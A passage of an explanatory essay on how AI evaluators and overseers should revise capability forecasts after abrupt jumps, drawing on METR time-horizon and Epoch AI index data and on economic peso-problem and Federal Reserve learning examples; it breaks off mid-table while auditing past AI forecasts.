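# How AI evaluators and overseers should update when capabilities change abruptly

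## What it means for AI capabilities to change regime

AI oversight relies on estimates of what AI models can do and how much harm they could cause. Evaluators base these estimates largely on tests of existing models and extrapolate from the results. If scores have risen steadily for two years, for example, the natural forecast is a similar rise for the next model. This works as long as the process that produced the old results stays the same. Economists call such a stable period a regime, and a lasting change in the process a structural break. After a break, anyone who relies on the old results has to decide how much to revise their estimates, and how quickly.

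A case from early 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. Through 2024 and 2025 the longest horizons grew at a steady exponential pace. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since the start of 2024 at 89 days and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November, at 320 minutes (just over five hours). On 5 February, 73 days after that release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for the new model, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours.

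How far that is above the trend depends on how much of the past the evaluator counts as the trend. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 89 days gives 9.4 hours by the release date. The average doubling time since 2023, 131 days, gives 7.8 hours, and the average since 2019, 196 days, gives 6.9 hours.

Chance could account for some of the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, and Opus 4.5 was already at the bottom of that range. The interval is wide because METR has few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted them. Cotra, who works at METR, still doubts that luck explains the whole result, because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours on at least some attempts. An evaluator who attributes the result to chance should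 run more tests and keep the forecast unchanged.

The test itself may also be at fault. The March correction fixed a mistake in the curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). When METR then excluded tasks with public text, which models might have seen in training, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, about where the older trends would have put it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the result. If the test were faulty, evaluators would need to fix it before using it to estimate risk.

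If the gain is real, it may be a single jump, after which models improve at the old pace from a higher level, or it may mean that progress has sped up. After a single jump, evaluators should reassess what the new model can do and raise the baseline, but they can keep their testing schedule. If progress has sped up, the schedule also needs to change, because a capability expected in two years may arrive in one.

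### What the measures measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, because scores crowd together near 0% and 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range by fitting one statistical model to the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks, which gives each AI model a single number for general capability. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), doesn't use release dates, so a bend in the scores over time cannot come from a built-in assumption about how fast models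 improve.

Opus 4.6 was not a leap on the ECI. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, it scores 155.0, just below the 155.1 of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released two months before Opus 4.6. The ECI and METR's horizons may disagree partly because they cover different tasks. METR's are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the ECI is meant to capture ability across many kinds of task. METR (2026) also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Capabilities may therefore change abruptly in one field but not in another.

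The time horizon is easy to misread in two ways. First, it measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Second, equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models that improved at a steady pace would seem to speed up as they passed through the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down after it.

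### Levels, slopes and curves

Suppose an evaluator tests the leading model every three months on a scale like the ECI's. The first four results are 100, 103, 106 and 109. The trend gives 112 for the fifth test, but the result is 118. The table shows how the series would continue under different explanations for the higher result, without the small random errors that real results would have. In the last row, growth was never steady.

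| What is happening | Test 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break, one lucky result | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Level break | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118 | 121 | 124 | 127 |
| Slope break | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118 | 127 | 136 | 145 |
| Smooth acceleration | 100 | 102 | 105 | 109 | 114 | 120 | 127 | 135 |

A level break is a one-off jump: the series moves up by 6 points and then gains 3 per test as before. A slope break is a lasting change in the rate of growth, here from 3 points per test to 9. In symbols, the result y of test number t is

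y = a + bt + e, up to test T

y = a + bt + c + d(t − T) + e, after test T

where a is the starting level, b the old rate of growth, e the random error of a single test and T the last test of the old regime. A level break is a value of c other than zero, and a slope break a value of d other than zero. In the table T is 4 and b is 3; the level break has c = 6, and the slope break has d = 6. A faulty test can imitate any of the rows, since a change in the scoring can shift or tilt the numbers while the models stay as they were.

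The terms "regime" and "break" fit smooth acceleration less well. The gain grows by one point with each test, and because this rule never changes, there is strictly speaking no break and no date that separates an old regime from a new one. An evaluator who extends a straight line from the first four results will still underestimate later results, and by more with each test. Real series can also combine these types of change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, and the one that best described the speed-up that came with "reasoning" models in 2024 had both a jump and a steeper slope.

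The first five results are the same under chance, a level break and a slope break, so they can't show which one occurred. Anthropic met this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, its models had followed a straight line, gaining 15 to 16 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the published chart, estimates a gain of about 8 points in the two months before Mythos Preview, when the old pace would have given fewer than 3. Anthropic's estimate of the new slope depended heavily on where it placed the break. Placing it at Opus 4.5 gave a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, while placing it one model later gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 was back on the old line. This is only weak evidence for a one-off jump, because Mythos Preview reportedly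 belongs to a larger class of model than the Opus series, and a smaller model's return to the old line is little guide to how the next large one will perform. Anthropic wrote that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

### Weighing one surprising result

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should shift a belief. Its handiest form uses odds, which compare the probabilities of two hypotheses:

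posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The posterior odds are the odds the evaluator should assign after seeing the evidence.

Suppose the evaluator gives a break a 10% probability before the fifth test, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a result as high as 118 would occur 40% of the time if a break had happened and 5% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 40/5 = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9. Although the result looks dramatic on a chart, the probability of a break is now only 8/17, or 47%.

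The answer depends heavily on how noisy the test is. If a result that high came up by chance 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the probability of a break only 18%. This is why METR's wide intervals matter, and they matter more for single models than for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human task times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

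The evaluator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each further result. A sixth test with another likelihood ratio of 8 would bring the odds of a break to 64 to 9, or 88%. This step assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent. If both tests contain the same faulty tasks, the second high score adds little to the first. Evidence for a break also does not by itself show which kind occurred. Either a level break or a slope break would put the fifth result at 118, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the evaluator's odds of one against the other do not change.

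### Overseers and their decisions

This reckoning is the job of overseers, meaning anyone who sets or applies rules for AI systems based on risk estimates. Some are regulators, such as the European AI Office. Others work in state institutes like Britain's AI Security Institute, in the safety teams of AI companies, or for outside evaluators. These roles overlap. METR, for example, gives the European office technical help, works with the British institute, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking and for "trusted partners", a title with no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

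Overseers produce risk estimates. Often a company writes the estimate and an outsider checks it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small staff survey. METR later got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a regulator who reads the public version has less evidence to update on than METR had.

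Overseers also set capability thresholds, the points at which a model or a company becomes subject to stricter rules. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a rate of progress rather than a level of capability, so deciding whether it has been met depends mostly on estimating how much progress has sped up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's July 2026 policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls in the middle of that range. Anthropic has stated that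 it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

Evaluators also have to decide which models to test, when, and how often. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and, with limited staff, skips some releases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators argue for outside testing while a model is still in training. The tests also need to be renewed because capabilities "are getting harder to measure", a phrase from the title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's November update.

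### Three delays

The lag is the time from a break until an estimate, or a rule based on it, reflects the new regime. It has three parts, with different causes.

The detection delay lasts until evaluators can see the break in the data. In the table, the slope break takes effect with test 5, but evaluators can't distinguish it from luck or a level break until test 6 at the earliest. With a test every three months, that means waiting three more months. Processing the results adds to the delay. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 fifteen days after the release and corrected it eleven days later, on 3 March.

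The belief delay is the time between a break appearing in the data and overseers' estimates reflecting it. It can be short for one person. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. On 5 March, two days after METR's correction, Cotra's guess was more than 100 hours. The delay can be longer for an institution, which has to persuade many people, some of whom will have good reasons to wait for another result.

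The rule delay is the time between a change in beliefs and the resulting change in rules. Someone has to draft the new rule, consult the people it affects and get it approved. If a body reviews its thresholds once a year and changes its mind just after a review, it may take almost twelve months to change the rule. Faster or more frequent testing doesn't shorten this part of the lag. A rule that refers to the pace of progress, like Anthropic's threshold, doesn't need to be amended when the pace doubles, though overseers still have to establish that it has doubled.

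## Why careful learners lag: evidence from currency markets and central banks

The belief delay is the hardest of the three delays to judge from outside. A careful overseer's estimates can stay too low for a year, test after test, which makes the overseer look careless or stubborn. Economists have found the same pattern in financial markets, even though people there lose money when they are wrong, and have worked out how careful forecasters can produce it.

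The usual way to check forecasters is to average their errors. If they use all the available information, their overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out, so some economists take an average far from zero as evidence of irrationality. But rational forecasters can also have lopsided errors, either because they are allowing for a rare change that hasn't happened yet or because a change has happened and they don't yet believe it will last. Economists use the term "peso problem" for both kinds of error, though some reserve it for the first. *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies* (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 2001), for example, treats learning as a separate explanation.

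### Waiting for a change

The name comes from the Mexican peso, which was fixed to the dollar until Mexico devalued it in 1976. Before then, traders allowed for a possible devaluation when pricing forward contracts, which set a price now for currency delivered later.

Suppose a peso is worth 8 cents and traders correctly believe there is a 2% chance each month that the government will halve its value. Their forecast for next month is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 cents. In every month without a devaluation, the forecast is 0.08 cents too low. The chance of two full years without one is 0.98 to the 24th power, or 62%, so the most likely result is 24 forecasts in a row that are too low. When a devaluation comes, the forecast is 3.92 cents too high, which offsets 49 of the small errors.

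An economist who checks only the record from before a devaluation will conclude that traders were biased. Krasker (1980) argued in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets* that a small probability of a large move can invalidate the standard tests of efficiency, and cited the market in German marks and British pounds during the German hyperinflation. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) says that prices reflecting such a possibility make markets "look flawed, even if they are not".

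The United States provided a test case between 1979 and 1982. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped steering short-term interest rates and instead targeted nonborrowed reserves, the reserves that banks hold without borrowing from the Fed. The average rate on one-month dollar deposits rose from 7.6% in the mid-1970s to 15.3%. Many observers expected political pressure to force the Fed back to its old policy, and it did abandon the new one in 1982. Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, examined how the expectation of a reversal affected interest rates before it happened. Traders who think rates may soon drop will accept a lower rate on a three-month deposit than they would if they expected rates to stay high. As long as the new policy lasts, they earn less than they would have by renewing one-month deposits, so they seem to have misjudged.

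Lewis used the gap between the two kinds of deposit to estimate how likely traders thought a policy change was. The estimated probability of a change within a month ranged from about 4% in the spring of 1980 to 48% in the summer of 1981, when short-term rates reached historic highs.

These figures fit the direction of the errors but are uncomfortably large. Lewis's main estimate, assuming a constant probability, was 25.6% a month. If that had been the true chance of the policy ending, it would have had about a 1 in 42,000 chance of lasting the three years it did. Even 10% a month, roughly the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, gives it only a 2% chance. Either traders were too sure that the Fed would abandon the policy, or the method overstates what they believed. The method is somewhat suspect because it produced impossible probabilities, below zero and above one, without an added assumption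 linking the one-month and two-month probabilities.

If a rare regime is missing from the record, the record cannot show how rare it is. To get around this, Bekaert and colleagues pooled short-term interest rates from seven industrial countries from 1972 to 1995, assuming that all seven followed the same process. In that process, a regime of high and volatile rates prevails 14.9% of the time. The United States spent only about 11% of the period in that regime, nearly all of it between 1979 and 1982.

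Bekaert and colleagues then asked whether this shortfall could explain a long-standing puzzle. In theory, a long-term interest rate is the average of the short-term rates that people expect, plus a constant. One standard test of the theory should give a slope of 1, but American data gave −2.0 for one-year bonds and −4.2 for five-year bonds. The researchers simulated 200,000 interest-rate histories in which the theory was true. Slopes far below 1 turned up much more often than the textbook formulas imply, so the evidence against the theory was weaker than it had looked, but the tests taken together still rejected it. The simulated histories with slopes as low as the American ones had spent only 2% to 5% of the time in the high-rate regime, much less than the United States did. Adding a small risk premium that varies over time reconciled the model with the one-year and three-year bonds but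 not with the five-year ones. The shortfall was therefore part of the explanation, but the researchers conclude that their model "cannot fully account" for the anomalies.

### Believing a change that has come

Between 1980 and 1985 the dollar was on average stronger than forward rates had implied, and surveyed traders had underpredicted it too. Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, asked how much of this could come from traders still learning about a lasting rise in Americans' demand for money. The dollar strengthens when people want to hold more dollars than the central bank supplies.

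In the model, money demand z grows each month by a constant plus random noise v:

old process: growth of z = δ₀ + v

new process: growth of z = δₙ + v, with δₙ larger than δ₀

Traders know both constants but not which process is operating. If P is the probability they give to the new one, their best forecast of growth is the weighted average (1 − P)δ₀ + Pδₙ. How far growth exceeds that forecast, on average, depends on which process is really operating:

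if the new process is operating: (1 − P)(δₙ − δ₀), so forecasts are too low

if the old process is operating: −P(δₙ − δ₀), so forecasts are too high

These two lines show both forms of the peso problem. Traders who allow for a change err in one direction while it has not happened and, with the same beliefs, in the opposite direction once it has. Weighting the first line by P and the second by 1 − P gives a sum of zero, so the forecasts are unbiased across all the situations in which traders hold such beliefs, but biased within each one.

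Lewis estimated growth at −0.303% a month under the old process and 0.362% under the new. Traders who give the new process a 10% probability forecast growth of −0.24%. If the new process is operating, that forecast is too low by 0.60 percentage points on average. At a 90% probability, the average shortfall is only 0.07 points. Until traders are convinced that the process has changed, they attribute too much of the permanent change to noise.

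Careful learners can't raise their probability of a break sooner without also raising it in the more numerous cases where nothing has changed. In the earlier example, a high fifth result raises the evaluator's probability of a break from 10% to 47%, and a lower result cuts it to 6.6%. The evaluator gives a high result an 8.5% chance, so the expected probability after the test is still 10%. If the break has happened, however, the chance of a high result is 40%, and the probability rises on average to 23%. Anyone who looks back later, knowing about the break, will see an estimate that rose gradually and will think each increase came too late.

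Currency traders face a further source of error that AI evaluators do not. An exchange rate depends on what people expect for all future months, so when traders raise P the dollar itself jumps, by

(1 + α)(δₙ − δ₀) × (the rise in P)

where α measures how strongly expectations move today's rate. A model's benchmark score does not rise because evaluators have come to expect a higher one, so this part of the result does not carry over to AI. How much that removes depends on α. With the lower of the two main values Lewis used, 0.8, the jumps make up less than a tenth of the average error from learning. With the higher, 14, they make up 40% to 47%.

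### The dollar after October 1981

From 1947 to 1981, Americans' spending per dollar of money grew by about 3.4% a year. In the autumn of 1981 it began to shrink, meaning people were holding more money for the same spending. Lewis dated the shift to October 1981 and calculated, for each month, how probable it should have seemed to traders that the change had happened. The columns below use different assumptions about how much doubt traders still had in mid-1984.

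| Month | Probability of new process, 0.1% doubt left | Probability of new process, 1% doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| January 1983 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| February 1983 | 55% | 11% |
| April 1983 | 11% | 1.2% |
| July 1983 | 73% | 21% |
| August 1983 | 97% | 74% |
| October 1983 | 84% | 35% |
| January 1984 | 98% | 82% |
| June 1984 | 99% | 92% |

A year after the shift, traders who applied Bayes' rule correctly would still have thought there was almost no chance that the process had changed. If the first column is right, four months later they would have put the chance at about 50%.

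Much of the drop from 55% in February to 11% in April comes from the method rather than a loss of confidence. The money-demand equation has three unknowns, so Lewis needed three months of data for each update, and each month's probability builds on the one from three months before. April's 11% is therefore an increase from January's 2.6%. At three-month intervals from October 1982, the first column rises from under 0.1% to 2.6%, 11%, 73%, 84% and 98%. There were also some real setbacks, such as the fall from 55% in February to 44% in May.

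The estimated lag depends partly on an assumption. Nobody recorded how sure traders were, so Lewis assumed that they had nearly finished learning by July 1984, about when academic studies were picking up the change, and worked backwards. The data determine how far each update moves the odds, but the assumed endpoint sets their level. Raising the assumed remaining doubt in July 1984 from 0.1% to 1% divides the odds by about ten throughout. The probability then stays above one half from November 1983 instead of July, or 25 months after the shift instead of 21.

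Working backwards also implies that traders initially gave a shift a probability well under 1%, which Lewis considers reasonable because the shift seems to have surprised nearly everyone. Most of the delay came from this low starting point. In the first column, the probability for February 1982 is 0.2%. If traders had started at 10% that month, the same data would have raised their probability to roughly two-thirds by November 1982, instead of the calculated 3.6%.

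The paper concludes that learning explains "about half" of the dollar's underprediction. Forward rates underpredicted the dollar by an average of 0.95% a month against the German mark and 1.08% against the pound. The paper bases its conclusion on an α of 0.8, at which learning produces an average error of 0.42% to 0.50%. With α at 14, learning produces 0.71% to 0.77%, and an α of about 24 to 26 would account for the whole error against the mark. Some economists put α as high as 100, so half is a cautious figure, but it depends on a parameter whose value nobody had established.

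These calculations also assume that traders knew the new growth rate, which they could not have known, since Lewis estimated it from data running to June 1984. In a second version, traders suspect a change but know nothing about the new growth rate, and have to learn it from the same monthly figures. Working backwards no longer gives sensible results, because traders would have had to begin 86% sure of the change to end with 5% doubt. Lewis therefore ran this version forwards from two starting probabilities. Traders who began at 50% had reached only 73% by June 1984, and those who began at 1% had reached 2.6%.

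Learning slows because a vague alternative is hard to confirm. Traders who know that growth is either −0.303% or 0.362% can compare each month's figure with two definite forecasts. If growth might have changed to any value, they must spread their probability over so many values that no single figure fits the alternative especially well. An evaluator who suspects that AI progress has sped up, but has no particular rate in mind, faces the same problem.

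With α at 0.8, this version still gives average errors of 0.34% to 0.50%, much like the first. But its month-to-month errors are almost unrelated to the actual forward errors against the mark. Lewis concluded that real traders probably had at least some idea of what the new process looked like.

### Rival explanations

A forward rate may include payment for bearing risk as well as traders' forecasts. This could explain the errors of the early 1980s only if traders regarded the dollar as the riskier currency, but analysts at the time were calling it a "safe haven". The surveys also count against this explanation, because people gave their forecasts directly, with no payment for risk included, and the errors were generally even larger than those of forward rates.

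Bad forecasting is harder to exclude. Some traders may have kept expecting the dollar to return to its usual level, whatever the evidence. Lewis (1992), in *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading*, tested and rejected a simple model with a constant presence of such traders, but could not distinguish a peso problem from a market in which their influence varies over time. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* adds speculative bubbles as another possible explanation.

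The most serious objection appears at the end of Lewis's own 1989 paper. If traders were learning about a single shift, their errors should have died out once they had learned it. But the errors persisted over longer periods, so learning "cannot be the only explanation". Lewis suggests that risk premia and the anticipation of further policy changes may also have contributed. The argument that careful learners make one-sided errors after a break rests on arithmetic, not on the dollar evidence. That evidence bears on how large such errors are in practice, and it shows only that learning could have produced a good part of the traders' errors.

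### The Federal Reserve as a learner

AI overseers resemble a central bank more than currency traders, because they set rules as well as make forecasts. The Fed was learning about money demand at the same time as the market. It appears to have used projections of money demand to set its reserves target for the six to eight weeks between meetings. From 1981, people held much more money than most projections, including the Fed's, had allowed for. The Fed kept the target until the summer or autumn of 1982 and officially replaced it early in 1983, so the rule outlasted the relationship it was based on by nine months to a year. Lewis points out that even if the Fed had decided at once to meet the extra demand, it would have needed enough new data to correct its projections. It also took its longer-term targets seriously and seldom adjusted them, which added a delay in changing the rule to the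 delay in revising its beliefs.

The Fed still moved earlier than the modelled traders, who in October 1982 assigned almost no probability to the new process. It was probably responding to more than money demand. Interest rates had reached record levels in 1981, the country was in recession, and political pressure for a change was strong. The date when officials abandon a rule is therefore a poor guide to when they learned that its basis no longer held.

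The 1970s offer a longer and more damaging example. Potential output is what an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) compared the estimates published at the time with those available in 1999. In 1970 officials estimated that potential output was growing by 4.3% a year. That was sensible on past evidence, because actual output had grown by an average of 4.2% a year from 1950 to 1969, but a slowdown in productivity had already begun. From 1970 to 1998 growth averaged 2.8%. Officials lowered their estimate to 4% in 1974, 3.75% in 1976, 3.5% in 1977 and 3% in 1979, but it lagged behind the fall in growth throughout the decade.

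Errors in an estimated growth rate accumulate, so if annual growth is overstated by one point, the estimated level is about five points too high after five years. The official output gap was already wrong by about two percentage points in 1969 and by more than ten in 1975, and it always overstated spare capacity. Slow learning explains only part of this. Orphanides traces as much as five points of the 1975 error to early data that understated actual output and were later revised upward. Counting the whole error as a lag in beliefs would therefore overstate the lag considerably.

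Orphanides also tested whether a better rule would have helped. The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, sets the central bank's interest rate by formula:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½(inflation − 2) + ½(output gap)

Using the data available in 1999, the Taylor rule would have called for much higher interest rates in the 1970s than the Fed set, and economists had taken this as a sign that the rule would have prevented the decade's inflation. Using the data officials had at the time, it recommends roughly what the Fed did. The rule gives the output gap a weight of one half, so overestimating the shortfall in output by ten percentage points lowers the recommended rate by five. Following a formula removes discretion, but any lag in the inputs still affects the result.

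Estimates of the natural rate of unemployment, the level below which inflation tends to rise, went wrong in the same way. According to *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy* (Orphanides and Williams, 2003), policymakers put the rate at about 4% in the late 1960s and 5% in the late 1970s, whereas later estimates put it near 6% for the whole period. The correlation between the error in one quarter and the error in the next was 0.98, so errors hardly faded from quarter to quarter. Orphanides and Williams measured these errors against estimates from 2001 and 2002, which they warn may also need revision.

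Their model also has a feedback loop that the account of the dollar lacks, since traders' beliefs there had no effect on money demand. The Fed stimulated the economy to reach an unemployment rate that was too low. Inflation rose, people came to expect more of it, and their expectations pushed it up further. In simulations, a Fed that reacted less strongly to the supposed gap would have avoided the combination of high inflation and high unemployment. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate call the Fed's overestimate of the economy's capacity a "popular view" of why inflation rose so much, and oil prices are the best-known alternative. If AI developers adapt their models to an overseer's tests and thresholds, the overseer's errors could likewise change what it is trying to measure.

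### Reading a one-sided record

Even a careful forecaster would make a run of errors on one side after a break, so such a run doesn't prove that a forecaster reasons badly. The run would last longer if the prior probability of a break was lower or the data were noisier. The 21-month lag in the first column above corresponds to 21 monthly figures. An evaluator who tests one model a quarter would need more than five years to collect 21 results, though fewer would be needed if the break were larger or the test more precise.

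This excuse for lagging is weaker after repeated breaks. Lewis's traders face a single shift and have no earlier ones to learn from. A forecaster who has been through several breaks in the same direction has evidence about how often breaks occur, and should start the next time with a higher prior probability. A forecaster who keeps the old prior and is surprised by each new break has failed to learn from the record. Averaged over many episodes, including false alarms, a careful forecaster's errors should still cancel out.

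The peso example also shows why an overseer should take only limited comfort from a record without accidents. If each new AI model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, twelve releases in a row will pass without one 54% of the time. Even at 22% per release, this would happen about one time in twenty. Such a record is good evidence against very high risks, just as three years without a change of policy were evidence against a 25.6% monthly chance of one. But it barely helps distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk, and it is even weaker evidence about the next model if that model comes from a new regime.

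Overseers can sometimes look elsewhere for events missing from their own data, as Bekaert and colleagues did. The highest short-term interest rate in their American data was 16.3%, but Italy, Japan and Australia had all seen rates above 19%. AI overseers could pool incidents and test results across companies and types of model, but this would help only to the extent that the same process underlies them all.

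## Checking past forecasts for lag: the AI record since 2024

An overseer can check whether AI forecasts lagged by comparing them with what happened. This takes some care, because a few striking underestimates can make a whole field's forecasts seem to lag even if most were accurate or too bold.

### How to audit a set of forecasts

The auditor first lists every forecast with its date, deadline and predicted value, ideally before looking at any outcomes. The error is the outcome minus the predicted value, so a positive error means progress was faster than expected.

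The next step is to count how many forecasts were too slow and how many were too fast. Suppose eight of nine were too slow. If each error were equally likely to go either way, there would be 512 equally likely patterns. At least eight forecasts are too slow in 10 of them, and at least eight are too fast in another 10. A split at least this lopsided would come up by chance 20/512 = 3.9% of the time.

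That figure assumes independent errors, and forecasts of the same trend don't have them. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts of coding scores, maths scores and time horizons will all tend to be too slow together. When the average correlation between n errors is ρ, they carry about as much information on the average error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, nine forecasts are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. Two independent forecasts will miss on the same side half the time by chance, so a split of eight to one would be weak evidence of lag.

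Errors should also stop recurring once forecasters have seen them. To test this, the auditor compares each error with the next one, using only pairs in which the forecaster knew the first outcome before making the second forecast. This excludes, for example, two forecasts for December 2026 made in June and August, which will usually miss in the same direction however well the forecaster learns.

The last check, which comes from the economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko, uses revisions to the forecast of a single quantity:

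later error = a + b × revision + noise

Forecasters revised by the right amount on average if b is zero, too little if it is positive, and too much if it is negative. Suppose growth on the ECI rises from 8 to 15 points a year, and a forecaster closes half the remaining gap with each revision. The first revision raises the forecast by 3.5 points, from 8 to 11.5, and leaves it 3.5 points too low. The second raises it by 1.75 points, to 13.25, and leaves it 1.75 points too low. The remaining error always equals the revision, so b is 1. In general, b = (1 − g)/g, where g is the gain, the share of the latest error that the forecaster adds to the estimate. A gain of one quarter gives a b of 3.

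A positive b doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because careful learners also produce one in the years after a break. For careful learners, it should disappear over a long record, but the AI record since 2024 is too short for this to happen.

### Dating the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI estimates that the pace of AI progress nearly doubled in April 2024. It fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Scores rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for that ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

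Even with hindsight, the evidence for a break in these data is moderate. The Bayes factor favoring two lines over one is 5.7. Used as a likelihood ratio, it would raise an evaluator's probability of a break from 10% to 39%. The analysis also did not consider smooth exponential growth as an alternative, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. It found none on the fourth, which comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The acceleration may therefore be largely confined to maths and programming, where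 software can check answers and companies can use those checks in training.

The date of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It estimates that trend at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

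All this became clear late. The analysis that found the April break includes Gemini 3 Flash, which Google DeepMind released on 17 December 2025, so Epoch AI must have published that version at least 20 months after the break. METR had suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up the year before, but it based the faster estimate on only six models.

Epoch AI launched the ECI in October 2025, so nobody could have used it in 2024 to see growth speed up. Had the index existed then, forecasters might have noticed within nine months. GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.3 for April 2024, and growth at the old pace would have brought the record to about 133 by mid-December. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scores 142.3, and the lower bound of its interval is 139.9. Much of the delay came from the lack of a suitable measure, and better reasoning would not have prevented that part of it.

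### Forecasts and outcomes

Two comparisons of past forecasts with results give enough detail to check for lag. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covered 18 months of forecasts. Todd writes about AI and takes part in LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own April 2025 scenario of very fast progress. They also cite the AI 2025 survey, in which forecasters predicted that year's benchmark scores and revenues.

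The table lists the clear misses for which the two scorings give figures or dates. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software bugs, LiveCodeBench Pro on competitive programming, and FrontierMath on very hard maths problems.

| Forecaster | Quantity and deadline | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
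| AI 2027 | OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | too slow | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI 2025 survey | Leading AI companies' total revenue, 2025 | about half the outcome | about twice the forecast | too slow | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
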